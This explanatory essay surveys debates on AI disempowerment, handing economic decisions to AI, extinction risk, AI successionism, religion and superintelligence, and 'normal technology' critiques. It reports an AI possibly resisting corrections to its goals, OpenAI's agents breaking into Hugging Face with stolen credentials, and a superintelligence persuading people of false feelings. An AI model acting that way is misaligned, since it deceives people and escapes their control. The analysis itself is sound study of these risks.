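The most obvious objection is that people could own the machines and might live on their investments, as retired people live on savings, with an AI to manage the money. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital wouldn't be enough. Nobody knows which assets will keep their value while technology transforms the economy, and ordinary savers couldn't buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic during the years when those companies grew fastest. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. People who lived entirely on investments would rely heavily on that protection, because, like pensioners today, they might have nothing to fall back on if they lost their savings, whereas workers can earn more. They would also be relying on the state at a time when it had little need of them.

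People could still vote, and a majority could tax the owners of AI and share out the money. This would work as long as officials carried out voters' decisions. But people can keep formal power after losing real power. The British government acts in the King's name, but he has almost no say in what it does. Voters could end up in a similar position if AI systems drafted the laws, advised the ministers and told the public how well things were working.

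Kulveit and colleagues recommend giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that these would help but not enough, because companies and governments would have AI delegates too. Today a large company can hire a better lawyer than you can, but its lawyer is still human, and yours might outsmart them. If you have a cheap AI model and the company pays for the best one available, you would probably lose. The company's AI systems could also coordinate closely, which would be harder for millions of personal delegates working for people who want different things.

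The essay concludes that people would need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. One reader suggests a giant parliament in which the government gives every citizen an equally powerful AI representative. The reader notes that this would work only if the government also banned more powerful private systems, so the proposal relies on the state's good behaviour as much as voting does.

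*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. The essay describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that well-aligned AI might make better decisions and even increase people's effective control over their situation. It adds that people could deal with problems as they arose. Its author guesses that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in human hands.

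The first of these points depends on whose wishes the AI follows. An AI that faithfully served a ministry might strengthen it against the public, and one that faithfully served a president could make him a dictator. The hope of responding in time is more persuasive, because people who see their wages fall can organise while employers and politicians still need them. But they might not want to if prices were also falling and every step brought better medicine and more free time.

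The process might not stay gradual, either. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of a gradual loss of control assume that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, bans or war long before people became powerless. Such a backlash might preserve human control, or it might give a government an excuse to replace its soldiers sooner.

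### The economic case for handing over decisions

Growiec and Prettner argue that an economy can't be fully automated while people still make its most important decisions. They call any transfer of these decisions to AI an "AI takeover", even when people agree to it. "Handover" is a clearer word for a voluntary transfer.

Production depends on managing companies, governing countries and commanding armies, and more machines can't make up for a decision that nobody has made yet. If people kept these tasks, human thinking would limit how fast the economy could grow. Thorstad used a similar point about bottlenecks as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Growiec and Prettner add that everyone has a reason to remove a bottleneck.

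Letting AI direct the economy could make it grow much faster. In Growiec and Prettner's model, an economy that people still direct grows by 1.75% a year and doubles in about 40 years, while one that AI directs might grow by 20–30% a year, doubling in about 2.6 years at the upper end. A company that insisted on human approval would lose customers to one that didn't, and an army slowed by it might lose a war. Growiec and Prettner doubt that everyone would pass up such advantages for long.

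This shows that people would have to give up control to get the fastest possible growth, but not that they would have to give up all control to get rich. A parliament could meet once a year to set the machines' objectives and let the machines make millions of daily choices. Its control would depend on whether its members understood what they were approving and could reverse it. People could also accept slower growth, but they would have to stop their rivals from pursuing faster growth.

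Growiec and Prettner also ask how much risk would be worth taking. They imagine a planner choosing for all of humanity between ordinary growth and an AI-run economy that grows by 30% a year but might kill everyone at the start. With a discount rate of 3% a year and what they consider a realistic attitude to risk, the planner chooses the AI-run economy only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. If the planner instead values every doubling of wealth equally, the limit rises to 45%. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how much people would gain from becoming very rich. Nearly all AI researchers' estimates of p(doom) are above 0.28%, and most are below 45%.

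### Surviving the handover is only the start

People who survived a handover would still face whatever the AI did next. Growiec and Prettner model this with a hazard rate, the yearly risk of extinction given that humanity has survived so far. If H is the sum of these yearly risks from the handover to year t, humanity's chance of surviving to year t is e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

If the risk stays at 1% a year, H reaches 1 after a century, so humanity has a 37% chance of lasting that long. If it starts at 1% but decays continuously at 5% a year, H never exceeds 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2, so humanity has an 82% chance of lasting forever. The table applies the formula to these two cases and two others. The percentages are illustrations, since nobody knows what the real risk would be.

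| Yearly risk of extinction after the handover | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Starts at 1% and decays by 5% a year | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Starts at 1%, reaches 0.5% after 100 years and 0.1% after 900 | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| Starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year | 61% | Almost 0% | 0% |

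In the third row, the risk t years after the handover is 1/(100 + t). It falls towards zero, but so slowly that its total over time grows without limit and extinction is eventually certain. People have a chance of lasting forever only if the risk falls fast enough for that total to stay finite. The fourth row shows that a safe beginning could be misleading, because nothing seems wrong at first but humanity's expected lifespan is only about 125 years.

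Growiec and Prettner describe several ways a danger could appear late. A well-meaning AI might fail to notice that its industry was slowly poisoning people. It might discover a technology for producing everything it had learned to value without something people need, such as breathable air. Or it might stop working and leave behind machines nobody knew how to run.

People who are still in charge can respond to a growing danger by spending more on safety. After a handover, they could do this only if the AI was "corrigible", meaning it would accept corrections to its goals. An AI that protected its original goals, as instrumental convergence suggests it would, might resist those corrections.

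A world run by people also has extinction risks, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, which a good AI might reduce. Growiec and Prettner still expect AI without guaranteed alignment and corrigibility to cut humanity's expected lifespan to mere decades, but this is a judgement that the formula can't confirm.

### People who would welcome a successor

Some people think that losing control to AI, or even being replaced by it, would be a success. The Mother Jones article *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) calls this view "AI successionism" and defines it as the belief that humans are merely a stepping stone to a "worthy successor".

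Over the years, Musk has moved towards accepting that humanity may be a "bootloader" for superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has no further function. In 2014 Musk hoped that humanity was not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. By April 2025 he thought it increasingly looked as if humanity was. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading "super intelligence to the stars" would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

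The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Musk's post to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. But the post doesn't say that people should disappear, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk still has concerns about AI safety. Arena Magazine points out that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader. The program just stops being active, and people could similarly survive without control of their future.

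Elon Musk described a future like this to The Economist earlier in 2026. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that he expects humans to lose meaningful control within about ten years and to receive a "universal high income" from governments. He put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10–20%. He doesn't think anyone can realistically stop the technology, so he prefers to keep building it and hope for abundance.

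Arena Magazine compares being a bootloader to being an immigrant at Ellis Island, since people often prepare the way for others. Many parents would be glad if their children surpassed them. But those immigrants made the journey for other human beings, and they didn't decide for everyone who stayed at home. It also matters whether the successors would have experiences. If they didn't, they could fill the galaxy with machinery and nobody would be there to enjoy it. If they did, their lives might be worth a great deal, but that alone wouldn't give people a reason to give up their own.

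The philosopher Émile Torres, a long-standing critic of these ideas, replies that hardly anyone wants this. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, writes that about 8.3 billion people live on Earth and about 8.3 billion of them don't want digital beings to take over. The second number is rhetorical, but Torres is surely right that enthusiasts are a tiny minority. Enthusiasts sometimes answer that others would change their minds if they understood how wonderful the future could be. Torres finds this highly dubious, because most people don't want to become software or colonise galaxies. Religious critics have further objections to the idea that humans exist to bring AI into being.

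Torres makes the same complaint about "Plan A", a hopeful scenario in *AI 2040*. In it, people first solve alignment and then willingly hand all power to trustworthy AI systems, which create a utopia. This differs from replacement because people are supposed to benefit. But Torres argues that its supporters haven't thought hard enough about how the world would get from human rule to AI rule when so many people would object. In the essay's title, Torres asks whether the result would be war, but presents this as a hypothesis and advocates only debate and persuasion.

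### Choice, drift and force

Plan A is meant to be a voluntary handover, so people would have to understand what they were giving up and be free to refuse. If a few executives or presidents decided for everyone, the rest of humanity would experience the handover as forced. The concentration of corporate power therefore matters even to someone who trusts the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about drift, in which AI ends up in charge without anyone deciding that it should be. Each company and ministry hands over a little control because its rivals have done so, and the result may be something that almost everyone would have voted against. LeCun and Zador argue that AI would have no desire to dominate, but that wouldn't prevent drift, which requires only that people want lower costs and faster decisions.

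A gradual loss of power that looks voluntary can still depend on force, as does the more familiar story in which an AI takes power from people who are trying to keep it. British monarchs gave up their last real powers fairly peacefully, but only after Parliament's side had beheaded Charles I and James II had fled the country. Similarly, a government that could no longer switch off its AI systems might agree to everything they proposed, and observers could not tell whether it was persuaded or had no alternative.

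Control depends partly on whether people can reverse a decision. A city that let AI run its hospitals for a five-year trial could keep enough trained staff to resume control, and have them practise doing so. The city would have to pay people to maintain skills they rarely used, an expense a competitor would gladly avoid.

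## What would happen to religion and spiritual life?

People who had lost control of their future could still pray, but survival wouldn't guarantee that they did. Spiritual life could end in four ways. Everyone could die. A ruler, human or machine, could stop people from practising their religion. Machines could replace priests, imams, monks and scriptures as the authorities people turn to. Or people could stop feeling any need for a spiritual life.

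Human survival wouldn't guarantee the survival of spiritual life. An AI with no motive to harm people would probably have no motive to persecute them for their beliefs either, so the reassuring view also gives some reason to expect religious freedom to last. But spiritual life could still weaken if machines answered people's deepest questions more patiently than the clergy do, or if life became so comfortable that fewer people asked such questions. Both could happen even if AI had no motive to harm anyone, and neither requires superintelligence.

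### Extinction and persecution

Many believers expect the dead to live on with God, so they wouldn't regard human extinction as the end of spiritual life. Extinction would still end human worship on Earth, and Catholic teaching doesn't treat faith as a reason to dismiss the danger. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis approved, says the fear that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival deserves serious attention. It considers misuse by malicious people the more pressing problem.

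Worship might also continue without humans. In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*, the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters (2022) quotes Laura Ammon and Randall Reed, who ask whether churches will accept AI systems as neighbours and invite them to join. They suggest that churches with falling membership might see an advantage in doing so. But worship by machines would continue spiritual life only if the machines could mean the words they sang, and nobody knows whether they could.

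Persecution has a poor record of stamping out religion. Japan banned Christianity in 1614, and within a few decades the country had no priests left. Yet in 1865 some villagers from near Nagasaki told a French missionary that they shared his faith, which their families had passed on in secret for more than two hundred years. The secret survived because the authorities couldn't watch every home. A superintelligence might be able to, though it would need a reason to do so. It might have one if a religion taught its followers to switch the machines off.

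### More intelligence or more love?

Kurzweil expects the Singularity to fulfil spiritual life. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he observes that religions describe God as having unlimited knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. He thinks evolution moves towards God without ever arriving, because it keeps producing more of these qualities but never an infinite amount. He therefore considers freeing human thought from the limits of the brain an essentially spiritual undertaking. *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, by the theologian Marius Dorobantu (2021), quotes Kurzweil's prediction that the universe's "dumb" matter will eventually become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

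Kurzweil's argument works only if love grows along with intelligence, and Peters denies that it would. Peters argues that Christian spirituality ranks love above intelligence because intelligence has no moral direction of its own. For him, spiritual progress would mean directing intelligence towards God, other people and the common good. He thinks intelligence is useful, but that people are wrong to treat it as the highest goal.

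He advises Christian theologians to board "the transhumanist train", the movement to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and to get off when it approaches danger. His conclusion resembles the orthogonality thesis, but it concerns what counts as spiritual growth and would hold even if every superintelligence were kind.

The Muslim writer Tamim Mobayed, whom Peters also quotes, makes a similar distinction. Secular transhumanists want to improve people's senses through science. Mobayed says that Islam calls on believers to purify their perceptions by remembering God more, so their progress depends on devotion rather than scientific mastery. If he is right, an implant that let you see in the dark wouldn't bring you closer to God, and a machine couldn't remember God for you.

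Some Buddhist thinkers don't separate intelligence from love so sharply. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), by the Buddhism scholar Thomas Doctor, the biologist Michael Levin and others, argues that care drives intelligence. It compares agents by the size, in space and time, of the goals they can pursue. A bacterium can respond to the sugar around it over the next few minutes, while a person can work for a peace that will come only after their death. A bodhisattva, a central figure in Mahayana Buddhism, goes much further and vows to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. The paper proposes this vow as a design principle for AI.

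This is an attractive goal for developers, but large goals aren't always compassionate. An AI with the goal of filling the galaxy with paperclips would have a vastly larger goal than a nurse, but none of the nurse's compassion. The bodhisattva is good because of the wish to relieve suffering, and developers would have to put that wish into a machine deliberately.

### Was humanity made to build its successor?

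If the universe exists to become more intelligent, humanity may have done its part once it builds something more intelligent than itself. Dorobantu calls this the "midwife proposal" and finds it in Kurzweil and the scientist James Lovelock. Lovelock expected electronic beings to think about 10,000 times faster than people, which is roughly how much faster people are than plants. He thought they would keep us around because living things help cool the planet, and that we should be glad to have played our part.

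Dorobantu doubts on scientific grounds that the universe favours intelligence. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so if it favoured intelligence, we would expect other civilisations to have started filling it with intelligent machines already, but we see no sign of them. Kurzweil and Lovelock answer that we are the first. Kurzweil admits that this is very improbable but reasons that somebody has to be first. Dorobantu prefers the explanation that intelligent life is extraordinarily rare, in which case it is hard to argue that the universe is striving to produce it. This is a good objection to the idea of a cosmic purpose, but not to the view that a universe full of brilliant machines would be a better one.

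Dorobantu's theological objection is that the universe doesn't need a more intelligent species to complete it. Christian thinkers have also described humanity as the point where the universe wakes up, and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin called humankind "evolution becoming conscious of itself". But Dorobantu says the purpose of this awakening is a free relationship of love between God and creatures who can respond. Humans can already respond, and Christians believe that God became one of them. Dorobantu also asks what would be left to do once all matter had become intelligent, and thinks Kurzweil and Lovelock have no convincing answer.

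Christians hope to go beyond their present limits. In the Eastern Orthodox tradition they seek "theosis", the closest possible union with God, in which a person is transformed but doesn't dissolve into God. Dorobantu argues that people approach theosis by giving themselves away in love, while Kurzweil wants to make the self larger and more powerful.

As Dorobantu recognises, none of this will persuade someone who doesn't share his religious beliefs. A Christian could also accept his argument and still welcome artificial minds. Parents who love their first child may want a second, and a God who loves human persons might love artificial ones too. Dorobantu's case is strongest against the idea that new minds would make the old ones unnecessary. But it concerns humanity's worth and can't predict what will happen to humanity. Even if God made people for a relationship with him, a superintelligence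 might destroy them, just as people destroy one another.

Dorobantu's moral objection matters more for religious freedom. If producing superintelligence were the purpose of everything, people might judge each human life by how much it contributed to that goal. They might treat anyone who refused technological enhancement as wicked and punish them. Dorobantu acknowledges that neither Kurzweil nor Lovelock proposes this. Still, the objection implies that human enthusiasts could persecute believers long before any machine could form a view about religion.

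### Machines as teachers and idols

The Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* says that some people are tempted to look to AI for meaning as society drifts away from God. It calls putting something people have made in God's place idolatry. AI may be more seductive than the idols mocked in the Psalms, which have mouths but can't speak, because AI does speak, or appears to. The note adds that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, since humans built it and trained it on human work, and that they would end up enslaved to what they had made.

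The note also denies that AI thinks. It says that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body, relationships with others and an openness to God, while AI only performs tasks. On this view, even a future AI that seemed truly intelligent would still only carry out functions, so no achievement by a machine could show that the Vatican was wrong. But the view gives little practical protection, because people may rely on a machine's spiritual advice whether or not the machine thinks.

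Pope Leo XIV has since given the subject greater weight by devoting an encyclical to it, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of workers in the industrial age. The choice of date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI as a social upheaval on the scale of industrialization.

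Several religious institutions have tried using machines as clergy. In 2017 a robot called Bless-U-2 gave blessings in five languages in Wittenberg, the German town where the Reformation began. Two years later the Kodaiji Temple in Kyoto introduced Mindar, a robot in the form of the Buddhist deity of mercy, which delivers a 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra.

In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues surveyed visitors to the Kodaiji temple who had just heard either the robot Mindar or a human preacher. They excluded 24 people who had come specially to see the robot, leaving 398. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, then worth about eight dollars, and could give any of it to the temple. A quarter gave nothing and 31% gave everything. Those who had heard Mindar found their preacher less credible and were less generous than those who had heard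 a human.

The researchers didn't decide who heard which preacher, and the two sermons were different, so something other than the robot could explain the result. Their second study, in a Taoist temple in Singapore, fixed both problems by randomly assigning people to hear the same sermon from a robot or a human. In a third study, people read a sermon online that they believed was written by either a person or an AI program, and the machine did worse in each study.

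Their explanation is that people learn religion from those who show that they believe it. If someone tells you a blue mushroom is safe, you will trust them more once they have eaten one. A monk who gives up marriage and possessions offers the same sort of evidence that he believes. A robot makes no such sacrifice, and most people don't think it can believe or suffer.

These experiments measured responses to a single sermon, mainly through donations, willingness to pass on the message and how committed people said they felt. They don't show what happens when someone confides in an AI every night for ten years. Mindar recites a fixed text, whereas a superintelligence could know every commentary in a believer's tradition and comfort a widow in her own dialect. If the credibility explanation is right, more ability wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot's sermons weren't failing for lack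 of skill. But the problem could disappear if people came to believe that the machine had feelings and had made sacrifices, and a superintelligence might persuade them of this whether or not it was true.

A machine could also gain influence without becoming a convincing priest. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, cite research in which people associated robots and AI more with gods than with humans, and evidence that people often trust an algorithm over a trained expert. Someone who finds a robot preacher absurd might still accept a chatbot's ruling on a moral question, because they expect a preacher to share their faith but may think a moral question needs only a correct answer.

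Not every religious tradition accepts that a correct answer settles a question. In a story in the Babylonian Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether a certain oven can become ritually impure. When he calls on heaven for support, a carob tree uproots itself, a stream runs backwards, and a voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua answers that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. A community that takes this story seriously could consult a superintelligence and still insist on deciding for itself. But it would have to keep educating people who were able to decide, and that would get harder if students could always ask the machine.

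### Would people stop feeling the need?

Religion has already lost many followers without superintelligence. The share of Americans who belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque fell from 70% in 1999 to 47% in 2020, according to Gallup figures in Chicago Booth's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle*. In the automation paper, Joshua Conrad Jackson and his colleagues asked whether robots and AI had contributed to declines like this.

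The researchers reasoned that people partly use religion as a tool. Shamans forecast the weather and choose cures, and Christians pray more when they are ill or short of money. When a machine can do the forecasting and curing, people have one less reason to ask for supernatural help. Ordinary science and technology also take away such reasons, but the researchers expected automation to have a stronger effect because people see it as almost superhuman. After a day-long seminar on AI, 76 business executives were more inclined to believe that automation lets people "break" the laws of nature.

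The largest study used surveys of more than two million people in 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. Jackson and colleagues compared each country's stock of industrial robots with the share of people who said religion was an important part of their daily life. Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots and hardly changed in countries with few. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for wealth, population, mobile phones, access to electricity and attitudes to having children. It also remained when they left out Muslim-majority countries, which had few robots and little religious decline.

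They then studied more than a million people in 110 US metropolitan areas. The areas where robot numbers grew fastest weren't noticeably less religious overall, but their religiosity fell by about 3% per decade between 2008 and 2016. Areas with slow robot growth showed no clear change. Incomes and people moving house didn't explain the difference.

However, a region that attracts robots may also attract young engineers, lose its old industries or change in some other way that weakens religion. It also isn't obvious why industrial robots would compete with priests. The studies of individuals are important for these reasons. The researchers followed 69,021 people in New Zealand for 11 years and employees of an Indonesian organisation that was introducing AI. In both groups, exposure to AI at work was associated with a loss of religious belief or commitment. In an experiment, learning about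 automation weakened people's religious conviction more than learning about equally impressive scientific advances did. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but the researchers were looking for a temporary loss of conviction, which is very different from leaving a religion.

Even if automation caused the whole pattern, the decline would be slow. If religiosity shrank by 3% every decade, about 74% of it would remain after a century (0.97^10). American membership fell by about 11 percentage points per decade, which suggests that most of that decline has other causes, although membership and the importance of religion aren't the same thing. The country data also end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT brought conversational AI to the public. Chatbots could have a much larger effect than robot arms, or a different kind of effect, since they can explain a scripture as readily as a disease.

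A second theory, more worrying for religion, comes from the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, who argue that people become less religious as their lives become safer and richer. Jackson and colleagues note that research supports this, since religiosity tends to rise after wars and natural disasters and fall as countries prosper. If this pattern held, a superintelligence that cured every disease and ended poverty might weaken organised religion more than one that devastated the world and left a few survivors.

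But this applies the theory well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested it. Even people with perfect health and unlimited money would have to live with grief, guilt, boredom and the knowledge that the universe might end. They might also have more time to think about these things than people who work for a living. The evidence helps explain why people practise religion when they need help, but it is much less useful for explaining why someone who needs nothing might still pray.

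### Worship when machines do everything better

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what would be worth doing if technology had solved every practical problem. People would lose their jobs and also practical reasons for other activities. A drug might keep them healthier than exercise, which they do partly for their health, a machine might put knowledge straight into their brains without study, and a robot might look after children better than even a devoted parent could. Bostrom thinks people could still value activities for their own sake, and set themselves goals that only their own effort would satisfy, as players do in a game.

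Contemplation and worship seem well placed to survive in such a world. The Vatican describes human intelligence as having a contemplative side, an openness to truth, goodness and beauty "beyond any utilitarian purpose". If you look at the stars in wonder, it doesn't matter that a telescope can detect more of them. A machine also can't thank God for your life on your behalf, even if it can write a more eloquent prayer.

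Religions do let people delegate some practices, though. Tibetan Buddhists put written mantras inside prayer wheels, and water or electric motors turn some of the wheels with nobody nearby. Wealthy Christians in medieval Europe paid for priests to say Mass for their souls long after their deaths. Believers who think that a prayer works by being said might be happy for a machine to say it a million times an hour. So a religious practice is safer from automation when its point is the worshipper's own attention or love than when its point is a result that someone else could produce.

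Many people meditate to feel calm, while others want to know God or understand the nature of the self. A safe device that made people calm at once would leave the first group with little reason to continue. In an earlier essay, which Peters quotes, Bostrom imagines future people who can "assume any internal state they choose", presumably including a mystic's bliss. But someone who wanted to know God or understand the self would still have to ask whether the bliss had shown them anything true, because a feeling can be induced without the thing it seems to reveal.

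But people have to learn to want contemplation. *Antiqua et Nova* quotes the French novelist Georges Bernanos, who worried less about the growing number of machines than about people who learn from childhood to "desire only what machines can give". It says this warning applies at least as well today. A child who could have any story, game or companion on demand might never sit still long enough to find out what silence is like. Even if nobody forbade contemplation or proved it pointless, it could become a minority skill that some parents and schools still teach, as some now teach Latin.

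Religious communities are also more fragile than private prayer, because they depend on people who come for different reasons. One person goes to the synagogue to worship, another because she is lonely, and a third because the congregation helped him when he lost his job. Machines might take away the second and third reasons without affecting the first. Jewish law traditionally requires ten adults for certain communal prayers, and in Orthodox congregations they must be men. If only six people still came, they could each pray alone but couldn't hold the full service.

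## How do critics of the Singularity story describe the danger?

Most of the objections so far concern one step in the argument, such as whether AI could improve itself explosively or would seek power. Other critics reject the whole story. Most of them still think AI can do harm, but they see the danger in unreliable products, powerful companies and frightened governments. They think talk of a hostile superintelligence makes these problems harder to solve.

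### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over several decades. They see AI as a tool rather than a separate species, and think people can keep control of it without scientific breakthroughs or drastic new laws.

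Their main argument is that AI will change the world slowly, because a better model changes little until somebody builds a useful product from it, people learn to use it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to complete that last step with electricity. A steam-powered factory drove its machines through belts and gears connected to one huge engine, and owners who only replaced that engine with an electric motor gained little. They gained much more once they realised they could send electric power wherever they needed it, and so lay out the whole factory around an assembly line.

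People adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The American company Epic made a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was no help in warning the doctor. Self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of trial and error because nobody can let a car crash millions of times to learn, whereas the program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

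A technology can be widely used and still account for little of the work people do. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but it still matters whether people depend on a technology or have only tried it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have years to notice and correct problems. That time would help with dangers that grow as AI spreads through the economy, including the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would help less against a system that caused a disaster before anyone had adopted it.

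### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it is able to do, from its power to change its surroundings. A brilliant strategist in a locked room has plenty of capability but almost no power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that more capable systems will inevitably be more powerful, dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor think power depends on what institutions allow a system to do, so they would focus on those institutions.

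They also think that people owe their abilities more to tools than to biology, and that AI is another tool. They therefore predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A chess computer wins because it can calculate far more than a person, but much of what decides an election may be unpredictable. If so, a good team with simple software could already be close to the limit of how accurately elections can be forecast.

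Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* forecast, replied that our ancestors on the African savannah faced no pressure to become perfect forecasters, so there is no reason to think humans have reached the limit of forecasting ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they mean trained people with modern tools, and that AI can improve human performance too. That is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to test, since a better AI could also make the humans better. The prediction about persuasion is also narrower than it sounds. An AI that raised more money for charity than a professional fundraiser wouldn't refute it, because the donors might be glad they gave.

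The distinction between capability and power is useful, but people keep giving power to capable AI systems. Companies give AI agents passwords and budgets because an agent that can act is worth more than one that can only advise. dkalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to weaken the barriers that slow adoption. An AI can also take power that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. They lost much of that access when Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people outside a system can still limit what it does.

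### How the theory fared in 2026

Narayanan defended the theory in a July 2026 keynote at a leading machine-learning conference in Seoul, which he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His best new evidence came from his team at Princeton, which tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply during that period, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

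The usual benchmarks don't reveal this problem. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, and a job that requires ten tasks in a row would then succeed only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10).

Narayanan also argued that AI hadn't replaced software engineers, although it had become very good at programming. He estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of their job. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what they released, and AI hadn't reduced either. About ten years ago, Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but there are more of them now.

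The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their guide that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But most of the attackers were copies of a model that OpenAI hadn't released, and the victim was another company. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, largely correctly, that the causes were ordinary security failures, such as poor isolation and warnings that staff misjudged. But they also write that keeping AI under control without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard", yet OpenAI, which has more experience with these systems than almost anyone, took until 20 July to realise that its own agents were responsible.

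In Seoul, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to great "Eureka moments", in which a scientist finds a surprising connection between distant fields. Later in 2026, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Narayanan had allowed for exceptions in narrow fields and had said that AI does best at tasks whose answers can be checked, as proofs can be in Lean. It is too early to tell whether the proof contains the sort of connection he described, since no human may yet fully understand it, but his claim that models are nowhere close looks much weaker than it did in July.

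Narayanan has also become more cautious about recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it. In Seoul he said people should take it seriously, and that his theory holds "unless and until" something like it makes the future very different from the past. He still denies that recursive self-improvement would automatically produce superintelligence. Like Kelly, he points to medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years no matter how clever the researchers are.

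The guide says that the whole theory might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The condition is clear, but it makes the theory less reassuring, because Wang and others expect recursive self-improvement soon. Someone who agrees with them can accept almost everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about electricity and still be afraid.

### Who benefits from the story?

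James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses more on who tells the story. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he points out that the loudest warnings come from people building the technology. A chief executive who says AI might destroy humanity, and that only a responsible company can prevent it, makes himself indispensable. He also gives investors a reason to overlook his losses, because ordinary measures of business hardly matter if the company is creating humanity's last invention.

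O'Sullivan thinks claims about dates serve the same purpose. For decades, people have predicted human-level AI within about twenty years, which is soon enough to justify enormous spending now but far enough away that nobody has to answer for the prediction. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". He regards this talk of inevitability as a way to avoid democratic control.

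O'Sullivan's most persuasive evidence comes from OpenAI. In November 2023, the company's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candour. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Many employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that companies drop their concern for humanity when it threatens profits. But someone who does fear superintelligence should find this story even more alarming, since it suggests that a company's own safeguards will fail when they are most needed.

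Other critics are blunter. In September 2026 Marx, a Canadian technology critic writing in Zeteo, compared warnings about the end of humanity to the plot of a blockbuster film and argued that the industry isn't a trustworthy source on its own technology. The writer Anna-Verena Nosthoff, in taz's *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*, calls most predictions of doom mere marketing because they advertise how powerful the product is. She contrasts them with a July 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 95% of the companies surveyed made no extra profit from generative AI. But slow adoption would also produce disappointing profits, so the study doesn't show that people who warn of disaster are insincere.

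Having a motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false, either. ITWeb, which shares many of these critics' suspicions, recalls that tobacco companies tried to weaken measures against smoking. The comparison is a little awkward for the critics, because tobacco companies protected their profits by playing down the danger, while AI executives draw attention to it. The critics can answer that being deadly doesn't help sell cigarettes, but investors may be attracted to a machine that seems powerful enough to take over the world. That may be right. But if the desire for profit can lead companies either to deny a danger or to exaggerate it, knowing that a company wants to make money tells us little about whether the danger is real.

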